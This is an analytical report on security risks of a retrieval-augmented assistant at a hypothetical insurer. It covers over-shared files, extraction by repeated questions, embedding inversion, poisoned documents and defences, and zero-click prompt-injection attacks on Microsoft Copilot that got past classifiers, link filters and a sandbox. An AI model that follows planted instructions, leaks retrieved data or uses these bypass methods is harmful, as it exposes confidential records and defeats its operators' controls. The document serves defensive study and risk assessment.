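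The formula does not take into account who is asking. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) calls this the gap between relevance and authorisation.

### Files that too many people can open

A list of salaries saved in a folder open to all staff may go unnoticed for years because nobody knows to look there. An assistant that searches the folder removes this accidental protection. An employee who asks how the company sets bonuses can receive the list without knowing that the folder exists. A permission check won't stop this, because all staff have permission to open the folder.

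Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, measured how often searches return documents from other departments. They created 300 documents for three invented departments and asked 300 questions that sought another department's documents, such as a finance employee looking for engineering documents. Without permission checks, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one chunk that the employee should not have seen. A company whose folders are open to everyone is in the same position. Ordinary questions would probably expose less, because these were designed to target other departments.

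The experiment doesn't show how many files a typical company shares too widely. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026), an article promoting a guide by the security firm Sygnia, lists AI agents with excessive permissions among the fastest-growing entry points for attackers, but gives no count of them. Calder would have to check its own folders before connecting them to the assistant, starting with those that all staff can open.

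### When the index and the originals disagree

An index is a copy, and the permissions on the original can change after the indexing program has run. If Calder removes an employee from the fraud team at 9 a.m. but doesn't update the index until midnight, the employee can still search the team's files for 15 hours.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports a much shorter delay, averaging 3.54 milliseconds, between a change to a document's record and the matching change to its embedding. However, the study simulated separate systems for records and embeddings by using separate tables in one database. At a real company, the delay depends mostly on how often the index updates.

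The copy can also lose its permission labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on RAG defences and reports new tests. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone, the model copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of tests. Hiding unlabelled documents would prevent this leak, but employees would then miss some documents they are entitled to see.

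In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat had summarised emails marked confidential, even though companies had set data loss prevention (DLP) rules to keep it away from them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the bug came to light on 21 January and affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. GMX reports that a Microsoft spokesperson told the BBC that users had written the emails themselves, and that the company has since deployed a fix worldwide.

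The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an incident summary marked as AI-generated, refers to "privacy breaches". Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft maintains no unauthorised access occurred. If that is correct, the bug shows that a confidentiality label can fail without anyone noticing at first, but not that employees read each other's mail.

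*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration, from 2024, that is closer to Calder's problem: Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

### Repeated questions from a permitted user

An adjuster about to join a competitor may have permission to read every guideline in the index. He can have the assistant reproduce them instead of opening hundreds of files. *The Good and The Bad (2024)* was an early study of this kind of extraction. As Tran and colleagues describe the method, the attacker types both parts of each question: some text that steers the search towards new chunks, and an instruction to repeat whatever the search finds.

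*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of the attack, allowing each 200 questions. On a store of Enron emails, the best one extracted 83.2% of the possible maximum from a system using GPT-5.1 and 88.3% from one using Gemini 3 Flash. The maximum is what 200 questions could return if every search found only new chunks. With five chunks per search, it would be 1,000 chunks, so 83.2% would be 832. That is less than 1% of a store with 100,000 chunks, but an employee could extract more by asking more questions.

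Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying two rates roughly predicts the result. In the GPT-5.1 test, the searches reached 85.7% of the maximum number of chunks, and 99.0% of the questions made the model reveal retrieved text. The product is 84.8%, close to the measured 83.2%.

The second rate varies greatly between models. The same attack extracted 6.8% from a system using DeepSeek-V3, while a different attack on that system extracted 64.4%. One failed attack would therefore be weak evidence that Calder's system is safe. Models that follow instructions better also tended to leak more, so upgrading the model could increase leakage.

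A filter on the answers can stop exact copying without protecting the information. Liu and colleagues tested one that removes any eight-word sequence matching a protected document. It reduced the share of tests in which models copied passages of 20 model tokens from between 64% and 89% to zero. But an attack program that adapted each question to the previous answer still recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts from one model after the first question and 48.3% within three.

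Most published tests would miss this, because only 11 of the 118 papers in the survey let the attacker ask several questions and adapt them to the answers. Permission checks limit which documents the departing adjuster can extract, but not how much he takes from those he is allowed to read. A daily limit on the number of different documents each person can retrieve would slow him down.

### Turning embeddings back into text

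An embedding inversion attack reconstructs text from its embedding. This exposes companies that store embeddings without the original text because they assume nobody can read them. A widely used method, vec2text, trains two models. The first generates a draft of the text from its embedding. The attacker then computes the draft's embedding, and the second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the draft. The attacker can repeat this correction several times.

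*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested vec2text on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with up to five rounds of correction. The table shows how often vec2text recovered the whole text, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
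| GTR-base (an older open model) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts were chatbot prompts rather than patient records. Many may have been easy to reconstruct because they used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers. A doctor's report in Calder's index would also be much longer than 80 characters. The original vec2text study in 2023 recovered 92% of texts that were 32 model tokens long in its best setting. The two studies used different texts and settings, so the lower figures here don't show that newer embeddings are safer.

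Training the attack on OpenAI's embeddings took about 61 hours on five graphics processors. *Embedding Inference Attack (2026)* describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no such training. The attacker only needs to be able to send text to the embedding model, which anyone can do with a commercial model.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases (2026)* explains that one proposed defence, multiplying every embedding by a secret number, is useless because an attacker can cancel the number by rescaling each embedding to a length of 1. Encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings works better. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, it reduced the overlap between reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. No protection for stored embeddings, including this encryption, stops the assistant from quoting the text in an answer.

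Deletion may also leave an embedding behind. Many vector databases link each embedding to its neighbours to speed up searches. *Ghost Vectors (2026)* found that entries marked as deleted can stay in this structure, where an attacker with access to the index files can still invert them. Liu and colleagues report that the recovered text overlaps with the original by 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by only 0.009 for clinical notes. The clinical figure is low partly because the attack model handles medical language badly. If a claimant asks Calder to erase a letter, rebuilding the index removes the leftover embedding.

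### Vector databases open to the internet

An intruder who can connect directly to the vector database can bypass the assistant. If the database stores the text alongside the embeddings, the intruder can read it without inverting the embeddings. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes uranium mining documents that anyone on the internet could search.

Counts of open databases are less informative than such cases. The security firm UpGuard surveyed 406 instances of Chroma, a popular vector database, that anyone could open without a login, and found that most were used only in basic ways. Foxxe Labs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites TrendAI's count of 2,500 exposed Chroma servers in late 2025. Neither count shows how many companies left confidential documents unprotected.

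A software flaw can also expose a company's database. Milvus, another vector database, opened a second network port by default, and anyone who could reach it could change data and manage login credentials without a password. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists the versions that fix it. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* warned of a Chroma flaw that could let outsiders run their own programs on exposed servers. These notices show that attacks were possible but don't establish that any happened.

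Using a hosted database also exposes a company to weaknesses in the provider's security. *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026) reported on 6 December that attackers had gained administrative access to the cloud infrastructure of the vector database company Qdrant. Attackers with such access can bypass any permission check that Calder builds into its assistant.

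Access restrictions on the original documents don't carry over to their embeddings, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* recommends giving the vector database its own access rights and isolating it from other networks.

### Checking permissions before or after the search

A system can check permissions **after the search** by finding the closest chunks and then discarding those the user may not read. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open permission-checking tool, describes how to do this before the model sees any text. The check can use current permissions instead of the labels in the index, which may be out of date.

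Filtering out restricted chunks after the search may leave almost nothing the user is allowed to read. Arceo and Narsing had the search fetch five times as many chunks as it needed and then filtered them. With 100 chunks in the store, the system found all the relevant documents that the user could read. With 1,000 it found 10%, and with 50,000 only 0.2%.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory (2026)*, a study of AI assistants whose stored memories have different permitted readers, found no such loss. But its tests had only eight distracting items and the search fetched 20, so the results always had room for the permitted items. Calder's shared index would be much more crowded.

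Liu and colleagues cite a study in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. But in the two experiments above, filtering kept all forbidden text from the user or the model. The studies probably counted different things. Forbidden text has already left the database when the filter runs, so it could end up in a log or temporary file even if the model never receives it.

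If the system checks permissions **before the search**, the database considers only chunks the user may read. This keeps forbidden text inside the database and leaves more room for useful results, but it depends on the labels in the index being correct and up to date. Budigi and Sirigiri compared a rule enforced by the database with a filter in the application, to which they deliberately added the kinds of bugs that occur in practice. The filter leaked in two of 1,000 queries, and the database rule leaked in none.

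The table shows leakage with and without effective checks. Arceo and Narsing used two checks, one on whether the user could search a store and another on each result.

| Study | What counted as a leak | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | A question returned another department's text | 98–100% | 0% |
| *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* | The model received an item the user could not read | 82% | 0% |
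| Budigi and Sirigiri | A query returned another customer's data | 0.2% (faulty application filter) | 0% (database rule) |

The zeros are not very surprising, because a correct rule applied to correct labels excludes forbidden text by definition. Arceo and Narsing assume that the labels are right and that the login system identifies each user correctly. Their checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, so speed is a poor reason to leave them out.

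**Separate indexes** for each role protect better against a faulty filter, because the adjusters' index doesn't contain the fraud team's messages. But separate indexes duplicate shared data. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing (2026)* notes that if m roles share a chunk, the system stores the chunk's embedding m times. Calder would have to correct or erase every copy, and a missed one would keep the old text available. It could limit this work by giving the fraud team its own index and using permission filters for documents that most staff share.

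Language models are a poor choice for deciding who may read what. *Authorization Before Retrieval (2026)* argues that these decisions should follow fixed rules outside the model. Liu and colleagues cite an AI-based role filter that scored 0.89 on a combined measure of missed and mistaken blocks, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter.

### Groups, shared channels and summaries

Most companies grant permissions to groups, so access depends on who belongs to each group as well as on the document's label. If the index stores a list of everyone on the fraud team, the list goes out of date when someone leaves. Storing only the team's name and looking up its members each time a user asks a question avoids this, provided someone keeps the team list current. A group called "all staff" may also include contractors whom the document's owner did not consider.

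The system also has to check the permissions of the person asking. Arceo and Narsing warn that AI agents often use their own login, which may open far more files than the user's does. They recommend checking permissions again at every turn of a conversation, because text retrieved earlier stays in the chat after a user loses access to its source.

Correctly checking the asker's permissions is not enough in a shared channel. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* points out that everyone in the channel sees the answer, but the system checks permissions only when it retrieves the text. If Calder's fraud investigator asks about Hill Garage in a channel that includes adjusters, the assistant can reveal the investigation to the adjusters.

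Saved summaries cause a similar problem. Suppose the investigator asks for a summary of the garage's invoices and her own confidential notes, then saves it to the shared drive. The indexing program treats the summary as a new document and gives it the drive's permissions, so any adjuster can retrieve it. To prevent this, Calder could restrict each summary to people who may read all of its sources. The assistant would have to record those sources when it wrote the summary, because the finished text may not show that part of it came from a confidential file.

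## Planting false documents for a model to retrieve

Permission checks control which passages an adjuster can see, but they can't verify whether those passages are true. A false document in Calder's index can therefore change the assistant's answers. Unlike poisoned training data, it needs no training run and can take effect as soon as the indexing program processes it.

### Two conditions for a planted text

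The attack that later research builds on comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker picks a question Q and a false answer R, then adds a set of planted texts, Γ (gamma), to the clean documents D. The system searches both and gives the model the k passages closest to the question, written E(Q; D ∪ Γ). Each planted text P has to meet two conditions:

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)
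- Generation condition: LLM(Q, P) = R

The first means P ranks among the top k passages. The second means the model answers R when P is the only passage it reads. The two can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question would rank very high but give the model no answer to copy.

Suppose Calder's customers have 30 days to report water damage. A customer who reported damage after 50 days emails the claims address a text saying the limit is 90 days. An adjuster later asks the assistant how long customers have, and the system retrieves the three passages that best match the question. The similarity scores here are invented.

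| Text in Calder's index | Deadline it gives | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text A | 90 days | 0.93 |
| Planted text B | 90 days | 0.92 |
| Planted text C | 90 days | 0.91 |
| Official guideline | 30 days | 0.90 |
| Adjuster's email quoting the guideline | 30 days | 0.86 |

If the customer plants only text A, the model receives it alongside the guideline and the adjuster's email. The attack can then fail even if text A meets both conditions, because one passage gives the deadline as 90 days and two give it as 30. If he plants all three texts, they fill every place and the model never receives the true deadline.

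### Why the first success rate was so high

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of search questions with answers in Wikipedia, even though the database held 2,681,468 clean passages. Their attacker could not read the database or query the model or the search system.

Five planted texts among 2.7 million could fill all the space available, because the model was given only five passages per question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, re-examined the same texts and found that they took all five places for 86 of 100 questions. The 97% therefore mostly measures what a model does when it is given only the attacker's version.

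### One or two planted texts

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question. Its attack, CorruptRAG, did better than earlier attacks under that limit. Two papers from September 2026 also used small numbers of planted texts.

In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted two texts and had the system retrieve ten passages, so clean passages outnumbered planted ones by at least four to one. They used the full databases, of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions from Natural Questions and 90.3% of those from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts to answer.

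InceptionRAG divides the false claim between the two texts. Neither states the false answer, but a model that reads both can infer it. This gets around the generation condition, which Zou and colleagues had applied to each text separately. It also gets past filters that inspect passages one at a time. InceptionRAG succeeded 72.3% of the time on Natural Questions against a filter that screens for passages with an abnormal influence on the model's attention. The older attacks succeeded at most 16.7% of the time.

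Using a more capable model may not help. In the InceptionRAG tests, larger models were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at drawing the inference. Plain false statements seem to mislead weaker models more often. In a test described below, with five planted texts among ten passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 30% of HotpotQA questions, while the much weaker Llama-2-13B did so for 77%.

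InceptionRAG's attacker also needs to be able to query the target system. He tunes the texts by sending them to the system with the question and reading its replies, making up to 25 attempts for a difficult question. Only staff can use Calder's assistant, so this version of the attack would suit a dishonest employee better than a claimant.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one text per question without querying the target system. Against four open models with 4 to 8 billion weights, the attack succeeded 86–91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. PoisonedRAG reached only 22–46% when limited to one text.

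However, the indexes in these tests were tiny. The Natural Questions index held 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, one for each target question, so almost half of it was poisoned. Planted passages made up a third of the HotpotQA index and about 1% of the MS MARCO index, which had 9,139 clean passages. The MS MARCO test is the most realistic of the three and has the lowest success rate. In that test, a planted text reached the top five for only 66% of questions, so the attack worked nearly every time the search found one.

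Lu and colleagues ran each test once. When they repeated the Natural Questions test on one model with the same stated settings, the success rate was 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack in any test. The paper therefore shows that one planted text can be enough for an attack to succeed, but it doesn't establish which attack is strongest.

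### Systems that reorder the results

Many RAG systems use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the search results by scoring each candidate passage together with the question. A planted text can score well in the first search by sharing the question's wording, but a reranker is more likely to give it a low score when the rest of the passage doesn't fit the question.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection this gives. Their system fetched 100 candidates and passed the reranker's top five to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They trained the reranker only on ordinary documents, not on attacks. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with five planted texts per question.

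| Attack | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, tuned on the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

A reranker gave good protection against attacks that didn't target it, but much less against the new attack, which Yang and colleagues designed to beat it. The attacker doesn't need the exact reranker that the company uses. On HotpotQA, texts tuned on one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time against that reranker and 65.8% of the time against another.

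With only one planted text, the tuned attack still succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions and 31.6% of MS MARCO questions. But the system tested was weak, and without an attack it correctly answered only 37.4% of the Natural Questions by the study's measure. A false text is more likely to succeed when the system often fails to find the true answer.

### Filtering, voting and weighing sources

The simplest filters score each passage on its own, often by perplexity, on the theory that planted text reads oddly. This fails when a language model wrote the planted text. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, a perplexity filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's texts for Natural Questions.

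Other filters look for groups of passages that are too similar to each other. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-identical copies and clusters the rest by the distance between their embeddings. It then deletes the most suspicious cluster of three or more passages, judging suspicion by how large the cluster is, how tightly packed it is and how close it is to the question.

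RobustRAG instead uses voting, in which the model answers from each passage separately and a program combines the answers. A planted text therefore can't influence how the model reads the others. This can guarantee a correct result if there are few enough planted texts. Zhang and colleagues also propose separating the documents to defend against InceptionRAG, whose two texts work only together. But separation also makes it harder to answer legitimate questions that need two documents. For example, an adjuster may have to combine a policy wording with a later amendment.

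A third approach weighs how reliable the passages are. ReliabilityRAG checks which passages contradict each other and tries to keep a consistent set.

Jiao and colleagues compared the three approaches on HotpotQA, using PoisonedRAG's texts and the same ten candidate passages for each defence. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
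|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG (voting) | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| ReliabilityRAG (reliability) | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG (filtering) | 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

Voting and consistency checks work less well when half the passages give the same false answer. With five planted texts, GPT-4o did worse with ReliabilityRAG than with no defence. GuardRAG's advantage comes from this repetition, because five texts containing the same claim form an obvious cluster.

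Across six models, GuardRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's average success rate to 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO. It also wrongly removed 3%, 6% and 10% of the clean passages, respectively, and 11.4% when there was no attack. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages, the filter removed 35.6% of the clean passages and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%.

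That last result is a problem for companies because their documents often repeat each other. Calder's 30-day deadline may appear in the guideline, a training handout and a dozen emails. GuardRAG could treat these as a coordinated attack, delete them and leave the customer's single text in place. It also requires at least three texts to form a cluster, so one or two planted texts cannot form a suspicious cluster by themselves. An attacker who knows about the filter can vary the wording across five texts, which raised the success rate to 23%.

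Some of these defences are also slow. Yang and colleagues measured about 2 seconds per question without a defence, 15 with RobustRAG and 10 with TrustRAG, another filter that looks for groups. Their tuned attack still succeeded 69.2% of the time against RobustRAG and 48.0% against TrustRAG.

### Tracing an answer to its source

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which calculates which words in each passage most affect the model's answer. If the same influential words turn up in several passages, TRACE raises an alarm before the model answers. Those words often reveal the false answer the attacker wanted.

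TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all the models tested at its most sensitive setting, and raised false alarms on 7.7% of clean questions at its strictest, but no single setting achieved both. A balanced setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If Calder's adjusters asked 1,000 clean questions a day, that would mean 130 false alarms. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three true passages supported the same answer, though that test used only 17 questions.

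Like GuardRAG, TRACE misses a single planted text, because it relies on suspicious words recurring across texts. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so Calder could not run it on a rented model.

Another kind of tracing can start only after someone notices a wrong answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) reruns the question with suspect stretches of text hidden to see whether the wrong answer goes away. This can identify a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate document, so the company can remove that sentence and keep the rest. The method works with a rented model, but the company must have logged the question, the answer and the exact passages in the prompt, and those logs are another copy of confidential text to protect.

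### What the filters actually detect

Kumar and Sahaym argue that published tests overstate how well many of these filters work. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. Ordinary documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can score well by detecting the repeated question without detecting any false content.

A survey of 21 published evaluations of defences confirmed that eight used planted texts containing the question. Five others used texts with a different giveaway, such as repeated passages or an unusual length. Two used texts with neither, and the remaining six were not described in enough detail to tell.

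To measure the effect, they took PoisonedRAG's own texts for Natural Questions and deleted only the repeated question. The search still found 93% of the texts in an index of about 24,000 documents. RAGuard, a filter that scores individual passages, missed 19.1% of the texts when they included the question and 76.3% when they didn't.

In a second experiment, on medical documents, all the planted texts were shorter than normal passages, so a program that only counted words caught every one without a false alarm. Kumar and Sahaym then padded the planted texts to a normal length, either with shuffled words that added no meaning or with ordinary prose. TrustRAG had missed none of the unpadded texts, but it missed 82.7% of those padded with shuffled words and 78.1% of those padded with ordinary prose.

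They also tested their own filter, which scores each passage and removes those above a fixed cut-off. After the padding, it missed 98.6% of the planted texts because they scored below the cut-off. The planted texts still tended to score higher than the clean ones, so the filter's AUC was 0.953, which most papers would report as a success. The paper's title refers to this gap between how well a filter ranks passages and how many planted ones it removes.

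Lowering the cut-off catches more planted passages but also removes more clean ones. If the filter removed 5% of clean passages, it would still miss 32.1% of the planted ones. At that rate, if each question retrieves ten clean passages and the errors are independent, about 40% of questions would lose at least one. Planted texts are also likely to be rare in a real company. If one retrieved passage in 10,000 were planted, the filter would discard about 500 clean passages for every planted one retrieved, whether or not it caught the planted one.

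Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-alarm rate at the cut-off that would be used in practice. Without that rate, a defence can look more useful than it is. On financial documents, for example, TrustRAG missed fewer than 1% of the planted texts but also removed 66.5% of the clean ones.

Kumar and Sahaym's critique has limits too. They tested each defence on only 40 questions per document collection and wrote most of the planted texts themselves from published templates. They also rebuilt seven of the defences, and an error in an earlier draft made one look far worse than it was. Their two warning signs, the repeated question and unusual length, are meant to predict which document collections make detection look too easy, but the prediction went in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of collection, attack and defence. The experiment with RAGuard is more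 convincing because it used the original attackers' texts and changed only one thing.

Some of the defence results still hold. Kumar and Sahaym ran the original code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender, another group filter, on five clean passages and PoisonedRAG's five planted ones.

| Filter | Planted texts removed, with the question | Planted texts removed, without it | Clean passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
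| TrustRAG | 99.6% | 98.0% | 12.2% |
| RAGDefender | 88.4% | 83.0% | 5.2–7.0% |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender both look for passages that resemble each other, so deleting the repeated question made little difference. When the filters checked only the top five search results, as their own code does, deleting the question lowered TrustRAG's removal rate from 99.0% to 85.0% and RAGDefender's from 71.4% to 59.6%. Even the 99.0% is less useful than it looks, because TrustRAG left the model with no passages to read for 84 of 100 questions.

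Deleting the question also makes the planted texts less likely to be retrieved. Without it, an average of 2.4 of the five planted texts reached the top five, compared with 4.8 before.

There is still fairly good evidence that group filters catch several similar texts aimed at one question, though they also remove some correct documents. This applies to GuardRAG too, and Jiao and colleagues usefully report what it wrongly removes. But PoisonedRAG plants five similar texts, and a real attacker need not do the same. Against one or two texts, the evidence for a reranker is stronger than for any of these filters, although the tuned attack beats the reranker more than half the time on Natural Questions.

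### How realistic the attack is

Every attack here assumes that the attacker can add a document to the store. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a real system would allow this. Zou and colleagues mention an insider as the route into a company's private database. Calder has also given outsiders a route by indexing the claims mailbox.

Calder could close that route without recognising poisoned text. It could keep the official guidelines in a separate index that only a few people can change, and have the assistant answer questions about deadlines from that index alone. The assistant would then never retrieve the customer's email for those questions. An employee with permission to edit guidelines could still plant a false one, so a second person should approve each change. Kumar and Sahaym's experiments can't be used to judge how well a filter based on a document's source would work,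 because in their data the source always identified the planted texts.

If Calder keeps everything in one index, showing the source of each answer is an easy precaution. An adjuster who sees that the 90-day limit comes from a customer's email has a good reason to check it.

The attacker also has to guess what people will ask, though not the exact wording. When Yang and colleagues had a program rephrase users' questions before the search, their tuned attack's success rate fell only from 72.2% to 63.8%. The number of wrong answers also depends on how often people ask the question. If adjusters asked about the water-damage deadline 20 times a day and the attack worked 60% of the time, the assistant would give 12 wrong answers a day. But adjusters probably know the answer to such a common question, so one of them would soon notice the error. A false answer to a rare question could go unnoticed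 for months but would affect few claims.

The customer who reported damage late needs only one wrong answer, in his own case. He can also predict the question fairly well, because someone at Calder will have to check whether he reported the damage in time.

The test questions, like this one, have short factual answers, such as a name or a date. Deciding whether a claim is suspicious, or how much a repair should cost, requires judgement and many documents. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how easily a planted text could sway such decisions.

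They also all come from the researchers' own test systems, mostly run on public question sets. DuckDuckGo's false summary about Donald Trump may be an example from outside research, but anyone can publish a page for a public search engine to find. In a company, a false deadline planted in a document would look much like an outdated guideline or an honest mistake, and without a log of the retrieved passages, nobody could tell afterwards which it was.

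## Hidden instructions that make an assistant send data out

The customer who plants a false deadline in Calder's index wants a wrong answer, but an outsider can use prompt injection to make the assistant steal files he could never open himself. He emails instructions to the claims address, and the assistant may follow them when it retrieves the message for an adjuster.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

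Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could hide another command in the text and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model receives the whole prompt as one run of text, with no separation between instructions and data. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a retrieved email, but no rule in the software stops it from doing so.

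The wording of a text also doesn't show whether the assistant should follow an instruction in it, because business documents are full of instructions. For example, a claimant may write, "Please send a copy of my file to my solicitor." If the adjuster asks what the claimant wants, the assistant should report this request, but if she asks it to deal with the letter, she may want it to send the file. The model has to determine who wrote each passage and what the user has authorised, and it can get either wrong.

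### The three ingredients

An attacker can steal data this way only if the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Willison had already seen such attacks on a dozen products.

Suppose an adjuster at Calder asks about a claim, and the search retrieves both the outsider's email and a claimant's medical report. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image, with part of the report hidden in the image's web address. The adjuster's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the text to the outsider's server. This can happen even if she never opened the email. Permission checks don't help, because she is allowed to read both documents.

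Removing any one ingredient prevents the theft, at a cost.

| Ingredient removed | How Calder could do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The assistant searches only guidelines that staff have written and approved | It can't answer questions about claimants' letters |
| Private data | A separate assistant reads each incoming letter and can see nothing else | The outsider could steal only his own letter, but the assistant can't compare it with the claim file |
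| A way out | The assistant can't load outside images, show outside links, open web pages or send email | The instructions can still distort the answer that the adjuster reads |

### Four attacks on Microsoft's Copilot

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published four attacks that combined all three ingredients in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Two were "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open a message or follow a link.

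| Attack | What the victim had to do | Data within reach | Way out | Fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Use Copilot normally | Chat history and anything Copilot had retrieved from email, files and Teams chats | An image request passed on by a Microsoft service | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Click a link | Email, calendar and company files | An image request passed on by Bing | Early June 2026 | None reported |
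| CoSnitch (August 2026) | Click a link | Connected email, calendar and file accounts, and Copilot chats | Copilot's own feature for opening web pages | 18 August 2026 | None seen by Varonis |
| ReLeak (December 2026) | Use Copilot normally | Work emails, chats and files | Images, saved files and program code | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past several protections in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A Microsoft classifier was supposed to stop hidden instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded their email as if it were meant for its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing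 them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other servers on request, so it passed the data on.

The attack still depended on Copilot retrieving the email, so the researchers wrote one message that matched questions on many different subjects.

Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. However, a shorter page from his team, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, mentions that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would remove the untrusted text this attack relied on, so his claim looks too strong. For an insurer, the setting would also remove most of the mail that adjusters want to ask about.

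The SearchLeak attack put its instructions in a link, so it needed no malicious email in the mailbox. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary filters for suspicious links would not block it. Microsoft had a protection that made images in Copilot's answers harmless, but it took effect only once the answer was complete, and the browser requested the image while the text was still appearing.

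Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers before Varonis published it, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, and Microsoft says in its advisory that customers need to do nothing. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft rated its severity 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, on the assumption that no click was needed.

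CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. It still matters to companies whose employees connect work accounts to a personal assistant. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot retrieved an email containing a readable password. The researchers found the flaw partly by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. Its explanations mentioned an undocumented setting that made the attack work. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and the repair took about eight months.

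Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the details of each path:

- **Program code, fixed on 17 September.** Copilot can run small programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no network connection. The researchers found a way to connect from inside it. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, at 8.6 out of 10.
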